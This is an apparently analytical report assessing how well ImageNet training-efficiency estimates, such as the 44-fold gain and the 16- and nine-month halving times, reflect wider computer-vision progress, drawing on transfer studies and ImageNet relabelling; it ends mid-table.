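# How well training efficiency on ImageNet represents progress in computer vision

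## What ImageNet-from-scratch efficiency measures

Computer vision is the branch of artificial intelligence that deals with images, such as naming what a photograph shows or finding and outlining the objects in it. Since the early 2010s, most leading systems have been neural networks, which are programs with millions of adjustable numbers, called weights, that are set by training on example images. These systems have improved a great deal, partly because developers use more computation to train them and partly because the methods are better. To separate the two causes, researchers can choose a fixed level of performance and measure how much less computation a newer method needs to reach it.

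Computer vision has two much-cited estimates of this kind. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) found that the computation needed to reach a given accuracy halved every 16 months between 2012 and 2019. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) estimated a halving time of nine months. Both papers measured accuracy on one task, classifying photographs from the ImageNet dataset.

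Forecasters use such figures well beyond image classification. Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses the nine-month estimate, among others, to model whether AI systems could speed up AI research in a self-sustaining way. The rate of efficiency progress accounts for 45% of the uncertainty in the answer, more than all the other inputs together, so it matters what the ImageNet figures measure.

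### The dataset, the score and the cost

ImageNet holds about 14 million photographs, sorted under some 21,800 concepts from WordNet, a lexical database of English. Efficiency estimates use a subset called ImageNet-1k, which this report calls "ImageNet" from here on. The organisers of an annual contest that began in 2010 chose 1,000 of the concepts as classes and, from 2012, kept the image set constant, with 1,281,167 photographs for training, 50,000 for validation and 100,000 for testing (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*). The photographs come from Flickr and other search engines, and paid crowd workers checked them. Each image has exactly one correct label. The classes are an odd mixture, and 120 of them are dog breeds.

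A classifier ranks classes for each image. Top-1 accuracy is the share of images for which the correct class is ranked first, and top-5 accuracy is the share for which it is among the first five. Because the organisers withheld the test labels, researchers often report results on the validation images instead. *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (2014), the paper on the VGG networks, does so for most of its experiments. The contest's winning top-5 error fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 16.4% in 2012, when a neural network called AlexNet won and started the current wave of interest in such networks. By 2017 the winning error was 2.25%, compared with roughly 5% for a trained human, and the organisers retired the classification track, as *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) recounts.

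The resource being measured is training compute, the number of floating-point operations (single additions or multiplications of decimal numbers) that a training run performs. For each image, the network computes its answer in a forward pass, then computes how to change every weight in a backward pass, which takes about twice as many operations. Training compute is therefore roughly three times the operations in a forward pass, multiplied by the number of training images and the number of epochs (passes through the whole training set). Training from scratch means starting from random weights and using only the benchmark's own training images.

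If an older method reaches a score with compute C and a newer method reaches the same score with C/f, the efficiency gain is f. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) call this a compute-equivalent gain. They write f as a function of C because they found that in language models, the advantage of the transformer, the current standard design, over the older LSTM was about 8-fold at an undemanding performance threshold and 29-fold at a harder one. A single multiplier therefore applies to a particular score and a particular starting method. One could also measure how much the score improves with the same compute, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates progress both ways. The two ImageNet figures are compute savings at equal accuracy.

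### Forty-four times less compute for AlexNet's accuracy

Hernandez and Brown of OpenAI used AlexNet's accuracy as a fixed target, which they set at 79.1% top-5, the score of a public re-implementation (the original paper had reported 83.0%). They trained later architectures from scratch, mostly with public code and its suggested settings, and recorded the epoch at which each one first reached the target. The compute needed to reach it is the number of operations per image multiplied by the images per epoch and the number of epochs.

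The most efficient network OpenAI found was EfficientNet-b0, from 2019. AlexNet needs 0.77 billion operations for a forward pass on one image, and it trained for 90 epochs. EfficientNet-b0 needs 0.39 billion and matched AlexNet after 4 epochs. Since an epoch has the same number of images for both networks, EfficientNet-b0 used 22 times fewer epochs and 2.0 times fewer operations per epoch, or 44 times less compute in total. OpenAI lists the totals as 3.1 teraflop/s-days for AlexNet and 0.069 for EfficientNet-b0. A teraflop/s-day is a trillion operations per second sustained for a day.

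A factor of 44 over the seven years from June 2012 to May 2019 is about five and a half doublings, or one every 15 to 16 months. Hernandez and Brown report 16 months. Moore's law at its original pace would have improved hardware by a factor of 11 over the same period. The table lists the networks that held the record at some point.

| Network | Date | Epochs to match AlexNet | Billion operations per image | Efficiency gain |
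|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | June 2012 | 90 | 0.77 | 1 |
| GoogLeNet | September 2014 | 8 | 2.00 | 4.3 |
| MobileNet v1 | April 2017 | 11 | 0.57 | 11 |
| ShuffleNet v1 | July 2017 | 24 | 0.14 | 21 |
| ShuffleNet v2 | June 2018 | 20 | 0.14 | 25 |
| EfficientNet-b0 | May 2019 | 4 | 0.39 | 44 |

Some well-known networks are missing from the record. ResNet-50 belongs to the family that won the 2015 contest and first beat the human error rate, yet its efficiency gain at AlexNet's accuracy is only about 2.2, less than GoogLeNet achieved a year earlier. VGG-11 needed more compute than AlexNet to reach AlexNet's accuracy, although its final accuracy was much higher, at 86.8%. The record tracks the least compute needed to reach a modest accuracy, so a network that needs more compute to reach that level scores poorly even if it goes on to reach a much higher one.

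The factor of 44 also depends on some choices that could reasonably have been made differently. AlexNet had reached 78.8% after 62 of its 90 epochs, and the remaining 28 added 0.3 percentage points. Hernandez and Brown note that the gain would have been 30 rather than 44 if AlexNet's developers had stopped at epoch 62. They also smoothed the schedule for reducing the training step size for every network except AlexNet, which often raised the measured efficiency by a factor of two to four. EfficientNet's developers supplied its epoch count by correspondence. Nobody had tuned the later networks to reach AlexNet's accuracy quickly, so better tuning could only have increased their gains.

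The halving time is much less sensitive to error than the gain. By the same arithmetic, a gain of 30 gives a halving time of about 17 months, and if the reported gain were off by a factor of two in either direction, the halving time would still be between roughly 13 and 19 months. Hernandez and Brown also tried a second target, ResNet-50's top-5 accuracy of 92.9%, and report a 10-fold gain and a halving time of 17 months. They describe this check as shallow, and it does look imprecise, because the two compute figures OpenAI lists for it, 17 and 0.75 teraflop/s-days, would make the gain closer to 23.

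The method counts only the final training run. It leaves out the trials that went into designing a network, although EfficientNet owes much of its performance to an automated search over designs. The method also starts from a score that some system has already reached, so it omits whatever AlexNet itself contributed in 2012. Hernandez and Brown suspect that such first-time capabilities make up a larger part of progress than later efficiency gains do.

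### A halving time from published results

Erdil and Besiroglu analyzed published results instead of training models themselves. They extended a collection that Thompson and colleagues had used in *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (2020) to 124 models with ImageNet scores, and estimated each model's training compute from its paper. They took at most three models per paper and excluded re-implementations and models that came from automated architecture search. This last rule appears to exclude EfficientNet, the end point of the 16-month trend. The two estimates therefore use the same benchmark but have little evidence in common.

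To these results they fitted a formula for top-1 accuracy P:

P = σ(C) × σ(D)

C = α₁ + α_year × (year − 2012) + α_compute × log(compute)

D = β₁ + β_year × (year − 2012) + β_data × log(training images)

Here σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The fit also allows for random noise around the predicted accuracy. Since the formula multiplies the compute term by the data term, a shortage of either limits accuracy even when the other is plentiful. Algorithmic progress is the gain in accuracy that comes with a later publication date when compute and data are equal. It can enter through α_year, as better use of compute, or through β_year, as better use of data. In the fit, the effect for compute is clear, but the effect for data is indistinguishable from zero.

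The halving time is the wait that is worth as much as a doubling of compute, which equals log 2 × α_compute / α_year. With the fitted values of 0.154 and 0.159, this comes to 0.67 years, or eight months. Erdil and Besiroglu repeated the fit on many random resamples of the data and obtained a mean of 8.95 months, with a 95% interval from 3.55 to 25.40. Effective compute, which is physical training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain since a reference year, therefore doubles about every nine months even if the hardware budget stays the same.

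The interval is very wide, ranging from about a tenfold improvement in efficiency per year to about 40%, and the 16-month figure falls well within it. Quoting nine months without the interval therefore overstates the precision of the regression. The formula also assumes a constant rate of progress because the sample is too small to estimate the rate year by year, and Erdil and Besiroglu warn against concluding that the pace was constant.

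They explain their shorter central estimate mainly by the choice of target. They argue that AlexNet's accuracy is an easy target, which older methods would soon have reached with extra compute alone, and that harder targets show faster progress. They estimate a halving time of 7.7 months at 60% top-1 accuracy, 6.7 at 80%, 5.4 at 84% and 0.67 at 88%. They therefore say that the choice of threshold can change the result tenfold, but nearly all of the spread comes from the step from 84% to 88%, close to the best accuracy that any model had reached without extra training data. They add that re-implementations benefit from modern software libraries and so hide some of the gains. That seems a weaker point, since faster libraries do not change a count of operations. It could apply only to models whose compute they inferred from hours of hardware use.

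The sample includes BiT-L, ViT-H/14 and ViT-e, three of the most accurate models of their time, which were pretrained on far more images than ImageNet contains rather than trained from scratch on ImageNet. Pretraining is training on one large dataset before training continues on the target task, and the continued training is called fine-tuning. The part of the network that is reused is the backbone, which turns an image into features, a set of numbers describing it. Developers add a classifier, an object detector or a segmenter (which outlines objects pixel by pixel) to the backbone, and the task on which the finished system is scored is called the downstream task. To test the features alone, researchers freeze the backbone and fit only a linear classifier to its output, which is called a linear probe. Web-scale pretraining uses hundreds of millions or billions of images, gathered largely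 from the web with labels, captions or neither. Some networks that learn from captions can then do zero-shot classification, which means matching a photograph to written class names without training on the benchmark's labelled images.

The regression counts a pretraining image the same as one more ImageNet image. In the online discussion of *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, their summary of the paper, the researchers acknowledge that the two differ. They tried correcting for transfer between datasets, but it worked no better. They add that more than half of the models in the sample used exactly the same ImageNet training set, so the data part of the formula is highly uncertain. The 16-month figure is therefore a from-scratch measure in the strict sense, while the nine-month figure comes from a mixed sample in which the pretrained models are near the top.

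### What "representative" could mean

Neither pair of authors claimed to have measured progress in computer vision as a whole. Hernandez and Brown said it was unclear how far their trend generalises, though they expected similar rates on tasks with similar investment where the field agrees it has made large progress. The reply about the nine-month figure was blunter: "ImageNet-1k is just a bad benchmark for evaluating computer vision models." That pair used ImageNet because the better benchmarks are too recent to have scores for older models. ImageNet's long record is a reason to use it, but it isn't evidence that training efficiency has improved at the same rate on other tasks.

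Someone who uses an ImageNet figure to represent computer vision may be claiming that a method that beats another on ImageNet also beats it on downstream tasks, such as distinguishing bird species or finding pedestrians in street scenes. This ranking should then also hold under distribution shift, where the test images differ from those the model was trained on. A model can do better under such a shift than expected from its ImageNet score, which researchers call effective robustness. A claim about ranking also needs to specify the measure, because even on ImageNet, VGG-11 ranks above AlexNet on final accuracy but below it on efficiency.

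A forecaster usually needs efficiency to improve at the same rate on other tasks, and this doesn't follow from networks ranking in the same order on them. Suppose the newest network also beats AlexNet on some detection task, but reduces compute there by only a factor of 3 instead of 44. The ranking would be the same, but the halving time on that task would be about four and a half years.

The claim can also be about the inputs to progress. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) names compute, algorithmic advances and data as three inputs to frontier AI. Training from scratch on ImageNet holds the data constant by design, so the measure does not capture improvements from collecting more images, filtering them better or learning from captions. This would be true even if rankings and rates matched on every other vision task.

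## When an efficiency gain on ImageNet carries over to another task

Studies of transfer usually test whether networks that are more accurate on ImageNet are also more accurate on a new task after being adapted to it. *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (Kornblith, Shlens and Le, 2018) tested this with 16 networks and 12 other classification datasets. But a forecaster's claim is about compute, for example that the 44-fold saving on ImageNet would also appear on a set of wildlife photographs. Comparing accuracies doesn't settle this, because the same difference in accuracy can correspond to a small difference in compute on one task and a large one on another.

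### A valid score and a valid inference

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) applies the concept of validity from psychological testing to benchmarks, treating a benchmark as a measuring instrument comparable to an intelligence test. On the account it adopts, validity is a property of an inference drawn from the score, not of the test. The score supports an inference only together with further assumptions, and a broader inference needs more of them. Anyone drawing an inference should state it exactly, list the conditions under which it would hold, collect evidence for and against each condition, and narrow the inference to what the evidence supports.

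They apply this procedure to ImageNet error rates. A generalization inference uses a model's error on the evaluation images to estimate its expected error on new images from the same source. It holds if the evaluation images are independent of the model, form a random sample and are numerous enough. An extrapolation inference extends the result to other image-classification benchmarks, and requires similar scores across related datasets and some agreement between different measures of accuracy. A conceptualization inference goes from the benchmarks to image classification itself, so the labels, images and scoring rule have to capture what classifying an image means. ImageNet falls short here because about 20% of its images have more than one plausible label, although only one counts as correct. The top-5 measure, which Hernandez and Brown used for their target, is a crude remedy. It gives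 full marks to an answer that includes the right breed of schnauzer even if the other four guesses are unrelated to dogs.

Freiesleben and Zezulka find good support for generalization, with some concern that researchers have reused the same evaluation images for years. Extrapolation largely holds for model rankings but fails for absolute error rates, which change sharply when the images change slightly. They therefore limit the inference to rankings, which they consider enough to track engineering progress.

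However, a halving time depends on how much models improve as well as how they rank. The choice of labels can change the size of a gain without changing the ranking. When experts gave each image every label that applied, the differences between models shrank. Showing that an efficiency gain carries over to another task therefore takes more than showing that the ranking does.

### A simple model of the downstream gain

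The following model is this report's own simplification, not a published result. It applies to a backbone that developers train on ImageNet and then adapt to a downstream task, and it counts only the compute used to train on ImageNet.

The model expresses an accuracy p in log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), so 50% becomes 0, 80% becomes 1.39 and 90% becomes 2.20. Kornblith and colleagues use the same scale because an extra percentage point means something different at 50% than at 99%. Adding a fixed amount to the log-odds multiplies the odds of a correct answer by the same factor at any accuracy.

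Let x be ImageNet accuracy and y downstream accuracy, both in log-odds, and let C be training compute. Each doubling of compute raises x by b. The new method has an efficiency gain of G on ImageNet, so it performs there as if it had G times the compute:

Old method on ImageNet: x = a + b × log₂(C)

New method on ImageNet: x = a + b × log₂(G × C)

Downstream, the old methods lie on a straight line of slope m. The new method may lie above or below that line by an offset d:

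Old method downstream: y = k + m × x

New method downstream: y = k + m × x + d

The downstream gain H is the factor by which the new method can cut its compute and still match the old method's downstream score. Giving the old method compute C and the new one C/H, and setting the two values of y equal, leaves m × b × log₂(H/G) = d. Hence:

H = G × 2^(d/(m·b))

One doubling of compute raises the downstream score by m × b, so the exponent is simply the offset converted into doublings.

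Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, use a similar chain to link compute to performance in language models. They assume that the log-odds of a downstream score are linear in a few underlying capabilities, that within a family of models each capability is linear in the logarithm of compute, and that families differ only in how efficiently they turn compute into capabilities. With only one capability, this is the case d = 0. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reports that such laws predict performance better than laws based directly on compute or parameter counts, which gives some support to splitting the problem this way.

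### What the slope and the offset do

If d is zero, the whole gain carries over, however shallow the slope, but this is easy to miss in a plot of accuracies. With b = 0.1, a 44-fold gain raises ImageNet log-odds by 0.55 at equal compute. If the old method scores 90% on the downstream task, the new method scores 94% with a slope of 1 but only 91% with a slope of 0.2. Even in the second case, the old method would need 44 times as much compute to gain that one percentage point, because with a shallow slope, extra compute raises downstream accuracy only slowly for both methods.

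The shallow slope matters once there is an offset. An offset of d = −0.2, for example, would lower an accuracy of 90% to about 88%. If G = 44, b = 0.1 and the slope is 1, each doubling of compute adds 0.1 downstream, so making up the offset takes two doublings and the gain falls from 44 to 11. Over the seven years from AlexNet to EfficientNet, that would lengthen the halving time to about 24 months. With a slope of 0.2, each doubling adds only 0.02, so making up the same offset takes ten doublings and the gain falls to 44/1,024, or about 0.04. The newer method then needs about 23 times more compute than the older one to reach the same downstream score.

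| Slope m | d = +0.1 | d = 0 | d = −0.1 | d = −0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88 | 44 | 22 | 11 |
| 0.5 | 176 | 44 | 11 | 2.8 |
| 0.2 | 1,408 | 44 | 1.4 | 0.04 |

When the slope is shallow, a positive offset inflates the downstream gain just as easily. A shallow slope also makes the gain hard to measure. On a test set of 5,000 images, an accuracy of 90% has a 95% margin of error of about 0.09 in log-odds. Even if the old methods' line were known perfectly, this would leave the downstream gain uncertain by a factor of about 2 either way at a slope of 1, and about 25 at a slope of 0.2. An accuracy study can therefore show that two networks perform almost equally well on a task while providing almost no evidence about which one trains more efficiently for it.

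The value b = 0.1 comes from Erdil and Besiroglu's regression. Their compute coefficient of 0.154 applies to natural logarithms, which is equivalent to 0.107 per doubling in the compute part of their formula. The example combines this value with a gain on top-5 accuracy, but their regression used top-1, so the example illustrates the mechanism and doesn't estimate the gain on any actual task.

Slopes as shallow as 0.2 are plausible. In *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023) fine-tuned 19 networks on six datasets that experts had assembled for practical uses, such as detecting eye disease. Among networks above 70% ImageNet accuracy, the slopes ranged from 0.00 to 0.29, and four of the six were no higher than 0.05. These slopes relate raw scores, so they have to be converted to log-odds before they can be used in the formula. For example,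 at 80% accuracy on ImageNet and 95% on a downstream task, a raw slope of 0.05 corresponds to about 0.17 in log-odds.

Large offsets also occur. Kornblith and colleagues examined four choices in the training of the Inception networks, including label smoothing, which trains a network to be slightly less than fully certain. These choices changed ImageNet accuracy by less than 1%. But when the researchers froze the features and fitted a linear classifier, the choices lowered average accuracy on the other datasets by about as much as the difference between the worst and best ImageNet networks. The networks ranged from 71.6% to 80.8% on ImageNet, a difference of 0.51 in log-odds. At b = 0.1, making up that difference takes about five doublings, or 35 times the compute, whatever the slope. A 44-fold gain would shrink to little more than 1-fold. Accuracy fell much less when they fine-tuned the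 whole network, so the offset depends on both the training method and how the network is reused.

There is some reason to expect a small offset for the 44-fold gain. Hernandez and Brown credit the gain mainly to sparser connections, batch normalization (rescaling the signals inside a network), residual connections (shortcuts between layers), better-proportioned networks and automated architecture search. They describe these techniques as relatively task-agnostic, but allow that they might bring only small gains on some other tasks. Architecture search seems the most likely to favour ImageNet, if the search scores candidate designs on ImageNet. But the step from ShuffleNet v2 to EfficientNet, which they attribute to search, contributed a factor of only about 1.8.

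### Where the assumptions can fail

The formula treats b as constant, but accuracy has a ceiling when the training images stay the same. Under Erdil and Besiroglu's fitted values, AlexNet's predicted accuracy is 61%, and at that level a method needs between two and three doublings of compute to make up an offset of −0.2 at a slope of 1. After 20 doublings of effective compute, predicted accuracy is 82%, and the same offset takes about 12 more doublings to make up. An offset that is a modest handicap at AlexNet's level can therefore cancel the entire gain near the ceiling. G may vary too, as it did in Gundlach and colleagues' language-model experiments, where the newer architecture's advantage grew with scale.

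The relation between ImageNet accuracy and downstream score may also be curved. In the data of Fang and colleagues, a line fitted to all the networks suggests strong transfer to several datasets, but the trend weakens or disappears above 70% ImageNet accuracy. Using the steeper line for recent networks would understate how much compute their offsets are equivalent to. If the slope reaches zero, the formula can't be used, because extra compute no longer raises the downstream score. A plateau can occur because the task is easy. Every competent network scores about 99% on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, for example, but one can still compare the compute needed to reach some lower score. A plateau well below what specialists achieve on the task is a failure of transfer. Fang and colleagues compare their networks with winning entries from public competitions to tell these cases apart.

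Another assumption is that the older methods all fall on one line relating ImageNet accuracy to downstream accuracy. When Kornblith and colleagues used publicly available networks, whose developers had trained them with different settings, the correlation between ImageNet accuracy and frozen-feature accuracy was low and not statistically significant. It became strong only after they retrained the networks uniformly. Without a common line, a new method's offset depends on which older network is the reference. The same method can have a large downstream gain over AlexNet and none over another network of the same period.

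The effect would be similar if performance depended on more than one underlying capability. Ruan and colleagues found that, across 77 language models, a single component explains nearly 80% of the variation in benchmark scores and three together explain about 97%. If vision has a comparable structure, a method could improve mainly the capabilities that matter for ImageNet and fall below the line on a task that depends on others.

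Finally, the model assumes that extra compute and better methods move a network along the same line. If better methods improve downstream performance only half as much as extra compute does for the same improvement in ImageNet log-odds, the downstream efficiency gain is the square root of G. A 44-fold gain on ImageNet then becomes a 6.6-fold gain downstream, and the halving time doubles.

The evidence is fairly encouraging where the task stays the same and only the images change. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained image classifiers and compared their accuracy on familiar data with their accuracy on shifted data. Changing the model size, training length or number of training images moved the classifiers along a single line relating the two accuracies, and on many datasets changing the architecture did too. Effective robustness is an offset from such a line.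 The paper offers a simplified explanation in which each class is a cloud of points, and the shift brings the clouds closer together, widens each one and displaces them in a random direction. With very many dimensions, a random displacement barely affects any particular linear classifier, so all of them stay close to one line. This explanation requires that training gave the classifiers no information about the direction of the shift, but extra pretraining data might provide some.

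Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, found much the same in language models. Across more than 6,000 saved stages of training, they related the loss (a measure of prediction error) on general text to the loss on downstream tasks. Changing the architecture or the optimizer settings hardly affected this relationship, but changing the pretraining data affected it substantially. This supports relying on ImageNet comparisons in which every method trains from scratch on the same images, because differences in data can't then shift the relationship. The finding is weaker evidence about downstream tasks that have new classes and their own training images. Fang and colleagues point out that improvements on ImageNet often failed to help on such tasks, even though they reliably helped on shifted images.

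Adapting a model to the downstream task also takes compute. Suppose fine-tuning each backbone, old or new, takes 5% of AlexNet's original training compute. Even with no offset, the total compute for pretraining and fine-tuning then falls about 14-fold rather than 44-fold.

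## Transfer to other image classification datasets

A difference in ImageNet accuracy is evidence of an efficiency gain on another task only if that accuracy is measured reliably. A good share of ImageNet's validation labels are wrong, and the errors affect some models more than others.

### Errors in ImageNet's own labels

In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled all 50,000 ImageNet validation images to create ReImageNet. They trained seven annotators, who worked through groups of related classes, revised the class definitions where the old names didn't fit the photographs, and drew a box around each object that stood out on first viewing. About 12% of the original labels were wrong. Of all the images, 3.8% show nothing from any of the 1,000 classes, 5.5% have a single valid label that differs from the original, and 2.8% have several valid labels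 that don't include the original. One photograph labelled "Saharan horned viper" shows a sidewinder, a similar-looking snake, which the annotators confirmed by tracing the picture to a wildlife biologist in Utah.

A third of the images (33.3%) have more than one valid label. Earlier relabelling projects estimated the share at between 11% and 22%. The new figure is higher partly because the annotators at first tried to mark every visible object. The original label of such images is often arbitrary. For example, one picture of a desk is labelled "computer mouse", although it also shows a keyboard and a mobile phone. The original label usually comes from the search query that retrieved the picture, and that query may not name the most prominent object.

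To see how much this matters, Volkov and colleagues scored ten models on both sets of labels. They excluded images with no valid class and counted any valid label as correct. The table shows five of the models.

| Model | Type | Original labels (%) | New labels (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Multimodal language model | 72.5 | 77.6 | +5.1 |
| Qwen3-VL | Multimodal language model | 71.0 | 77.0 | +6.1 |
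| SigLIP2-g | Vision-language model | 86.7 | 89.0 | +2.3 |
| EfficientNetV2 | Supervised | 87.1 | 88.2 | +1.2 |
| EVA-02 | Supervised | 91.3 | 91.4 | +0.1 |

Multimodal language models, which take images as input and answer in words, gain 5 to 6 points, while supervised models gain at most 1.2. This is probably because supervised models learned from ImageNet's training labels, which were collected in the same way as the validation labels. They can learn patterns in the labeling, such as which of several objects in an image is usually labeled and which snakes are often mislabeled. Language models have had much less opportunity to learn these patterns, and the original scoring counts many of their valid answers as errors.

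Comparing the two kinds of model on the original labels therefore exaggerates the supervised models' lead. EVA-02 is 18.8 points ahead of GPT-5.4 on the original labels and 13.7 points ahead on the new ones. The new labels can also change the ranking of models, as EfficientNetV2 beats SigLIP2-g by 0.3 points on the original labels but loses by 0.8 on the new ones. But most of the gap between supervised and language models remains, even on images that have exactly one valid label and were originally labeled correctly. On those images, EVA-02 scores 96.9% and GPT-5.4 scores 80.9%.

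The new labels may lean slightly the other way. In a final round of checking, still under way, annotators see anonymised suggestions from multimodal language models, and Volkov and colleagues acknowledge that these can influence their decisions. The comparison also depends on how the images are presented. EVA-02 beats Gemma 4, a language model, by 16 points on whole images, but on tight crops around individual objects its accuracy falls to 58.0%, slightly below Gemma 4's 59.7%.

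Label errors matter less for the efficiency estimates, which mostly compare supervised networks with each other. The new labels reduce the gap between EfficientNetV2 and a stronger supervised model, EfficientNet-L2, by only about a tenth in log-odds. At the highest accuracies, however, the errors are a serious problem. If the new labels are right, a classifier that always gave a valid answer could agree with the original labels on at most 88% of the images, so any network that scores higher must be reproducing some of the mistakes. Erdil and Besiroglu's most extreme halving time, 0.67 months, is for a target of 88%, where further gains in accuracy no longer have a clear meaning.

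An earlier relabelling supports this. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) reports that accuracy on the original and corrected labels rises together linearly, with a slope of 0.86, for the weaker half of the models it covers, but that the relationship weakens among the best ones. Several models already agreed with the corrected labels more often than ImageNet's own labels did. The 16-month figure is based on matching AlexNet's accuracy, which is far below that of these models.

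### Twelve datasets from the web

The best-known evidence that networks with higher ImageNet accuracy also do better on other datasets comes from Kornblith and colleagues. Their 12 datasets range in size from 2,040 training images (flowers) to 75,750 (food), and include birds, cars, aircraft, textures, and indoor and outdoor scenes. They tested each of 16 networks in three ways: fitting a linear probe to its frozen features, fine-tuning it, and training the same architecture from scratch on the new dataset.

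The correlation between ImageNet accuracy and average accuracy on the 12 new datasets was 0.99 with frozen features and 0.96 with fine-tuning, where 1 would be a perfect straight line. Because each network's results are averaged, one that does unexpectedly well on cars and badly on textures can still fall exactly on the line. Predictions from ImageNet accuracy are therefore less certain for a single dataset than for the average over a collection like this one.

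Training from scratch gave an average correlation of only 0.55. This result is the most relevant to the 44-fold gain, because it tests whether a better architecture remains better when it has to learn from different images. On the seven datasets with fewer than 10,000 training images, the correlation was 0.29 and not statistically significant, but on the five larger ones it was 0.86. A few thousand images may be too few for the advantages of a better architecture to show.

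There were two exceptions. First, frozen features were sensitive to training settings such as label smoothing, which left a correlation of just 0.37 among publicly available networks. The second was fine-grained datasets, where the classes differ only in small details. Inception v4 reached 92.7% on Stanford Cars when trained from scratch and 93.3% when it started from ImageNet weights. On a dataset of aircraft models, it reached 88.8% and 89.0%. ImageNet contains more car photographs than Stanford Cars, but it sorts them into 10 broad classes, whereas Stanford Cars has 196 combinations of make, model and year.

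Features learned on ImageNet added little on the two fine-grained datasets, but the better ImageNet architectures still scored higher on both. The efficiency figures are about architectures and training methods, which a developer can apply to any set of images, so this exception weakens them less than it would if they were about learned features.

Kornblith and colleagues also measured how many training steps Inception v4 took to reach 90% of its best odds of a correct answer on each dataset. It took 1,151 steps on average when starting from ImageNet weights and 19,531 when starting from scratch, a 17-fold difference. Like the 44-fold gain, this is a saving at a fixed level of performance, but it comes from reusing earlier training. A from-scratch measure leaves out this saving, although most people who build a classifier for a small dataset can benefit from it.

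### Training from scratch on other images

Tuggener, Schmidhuber and Stadelmann (2021), in *Is it enough to optimize CNN architectures on ImageNet?*, ran a much larger comparison of networks trained from scratch. They generated 500 random designs for convolutional networks, which apply small filters across an image, and trained each design on ImageNet and on eight other datasets. The designs varied in depth and width, but each needed between 360 and 400 million operations for a forward pass, and all of them trained for the same number of epochs on any given dataset.

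The study's 500 networks use nearly the same compute, so ranking them by their scores on a dataset is close to ranking them by efficiency. The ranking doesn't measure how much compute a better network could save.

The table gives the rank correlation (Spearman's ρ) between each dataset and ImageNet. It is 1 if the networks rank in the same order on both, 0 if the two orders are unrelated, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The last column compares each dataset with the version of ImageNet nearest to it in number of classes, either the full set or a reduced version with 2, 5, 10 or 100 classes.

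| Dataset | Classes | Images | ρ with ImageNet | ρ with nearest version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insects | 291 | 63,000 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Skin lesions (HAM10000) | 7 | 10,000 | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| Coral reefs (MLC2008) | 9 | 43,000 | 0.48 | 0.81 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 60,000 | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| Cracks in concrete | 2 | 40,000 | 0.00 | 0.11 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 60,000 | −0.10 | 0.45 |
| Natural scenes | 6 | 25,000 | −0.38 | 0.19 |
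| Power lines | 2 | 8,000 | −0.44 | 0.29 |

On the last three datasets, picking a network by its ImageNet score would be worse than picking one at random. The zero correlation for concrete means little, because nearly every network had an error below 0.5%. The number of classes partly explains the negative correlations. When Tuggener and colleagues cut ImageNet down to two classes, the ranking of the networks became practically independent of their ranking on the full set. Matching the number of classes raised the average correlation with the other datasets from 0.19 to 0.51. Fewer classes also means fewer images, so the researchers made another version of ImageNet with all 1,000 classes but only 10 images in each. This version improved the correlation much less on the three datasets where they tried it.

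Depth seems to be part of the reason. The best networks on ImageNet had at least ten blocks of layers, while the best ones on power lines, natural scenes and CIFAR-100 had fewer than ten. Deeper networks did worse on these three datasets even on the training images, so overfitting is not the cause. Short training does not seem to explain the result either, although 20 epochs on 8,000 power-line images is very little. When Tuggener and colleagues trained the five best and five worst networks on power lines and natural scenes for five times as long, the order hardly changed. On CIFAR-10 they trained all 500 networks for 200 epochs instead of 30, and the correlation with ImageNet became slightly weaker.

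The main limitation is that the networks are random designs, which don't represent historical progress. All 500 contain residual connections, one of the techniques that Hernandez and Brown credit for the 44-fold gain, so the study can't show whether introducing them helped on the power line dataset. It compares networks of different proportions within one broad family, and its evidence is strongest against the assumption that fine adjustments to depth and width, like those an automated search makes, carry over from ImageNet to a task with a handful of classes.

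In *ImageNot*, Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) took architectures that researchers had developed for ImageNet over the years and trained each from scratch on a new dataset, built to be as different from ImageNet as possible. The new dataset matches ImageNet only in scale and number of classes, according to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*. Freiesleben and Zezulka report that the comparison covered six well-known methods. The six ranked in the same order on both datasets, which would happen by chance only once in 720 times.

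Salaudeen and Hardt also found that the size of each architecture's improvement over earlier ones on ImageNet correlated strongly with the size of its improvement on ImageNot. This supports the efficiency figures better than a stable ranking alone, because if the improvements had been much larger or smaller on ImageNot, the compute savings would usually have differed too. However, the study compared accuracies, not the compute needed to reach a fixed score. ImageNot also has the same number of images and classes as ImageNet, and these were the two properties that mattered in the other from-scratch experiments. The result therefore supports extending the ImageNet figures to other large datasets with many classes, but it remains as uncertain as before whether they apply to small datasets with few classes.

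### Images collected for a practical purpose

Fang and colleagues suspected that the 12 datasets in the earlier transfer study were too similar to ImageNet. They found that all 12 came from the web, often through keyword searches on Flickr or Google. For their own six datasets, they used images that people had collected for the task itself. They fine-tuned 19 networks, ranging from AlexNet to recent transformers, with ImageNet accuracies between 57% and 83%, and optimized the settings extensively for each one.

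The table covers only networks above 70% ImageNet accuracy because the overall trend depends largely on the weakest networks. The slope is the gain on the new task, in points on a 100-point scale, for each additional point on ImageNet.

| Dataset | Task | Correlation | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human Protein Atlas | Locating proteins in microscope images | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| Caltech Camera Traps | Identifying wild animals | 0.17 | 0.11 |
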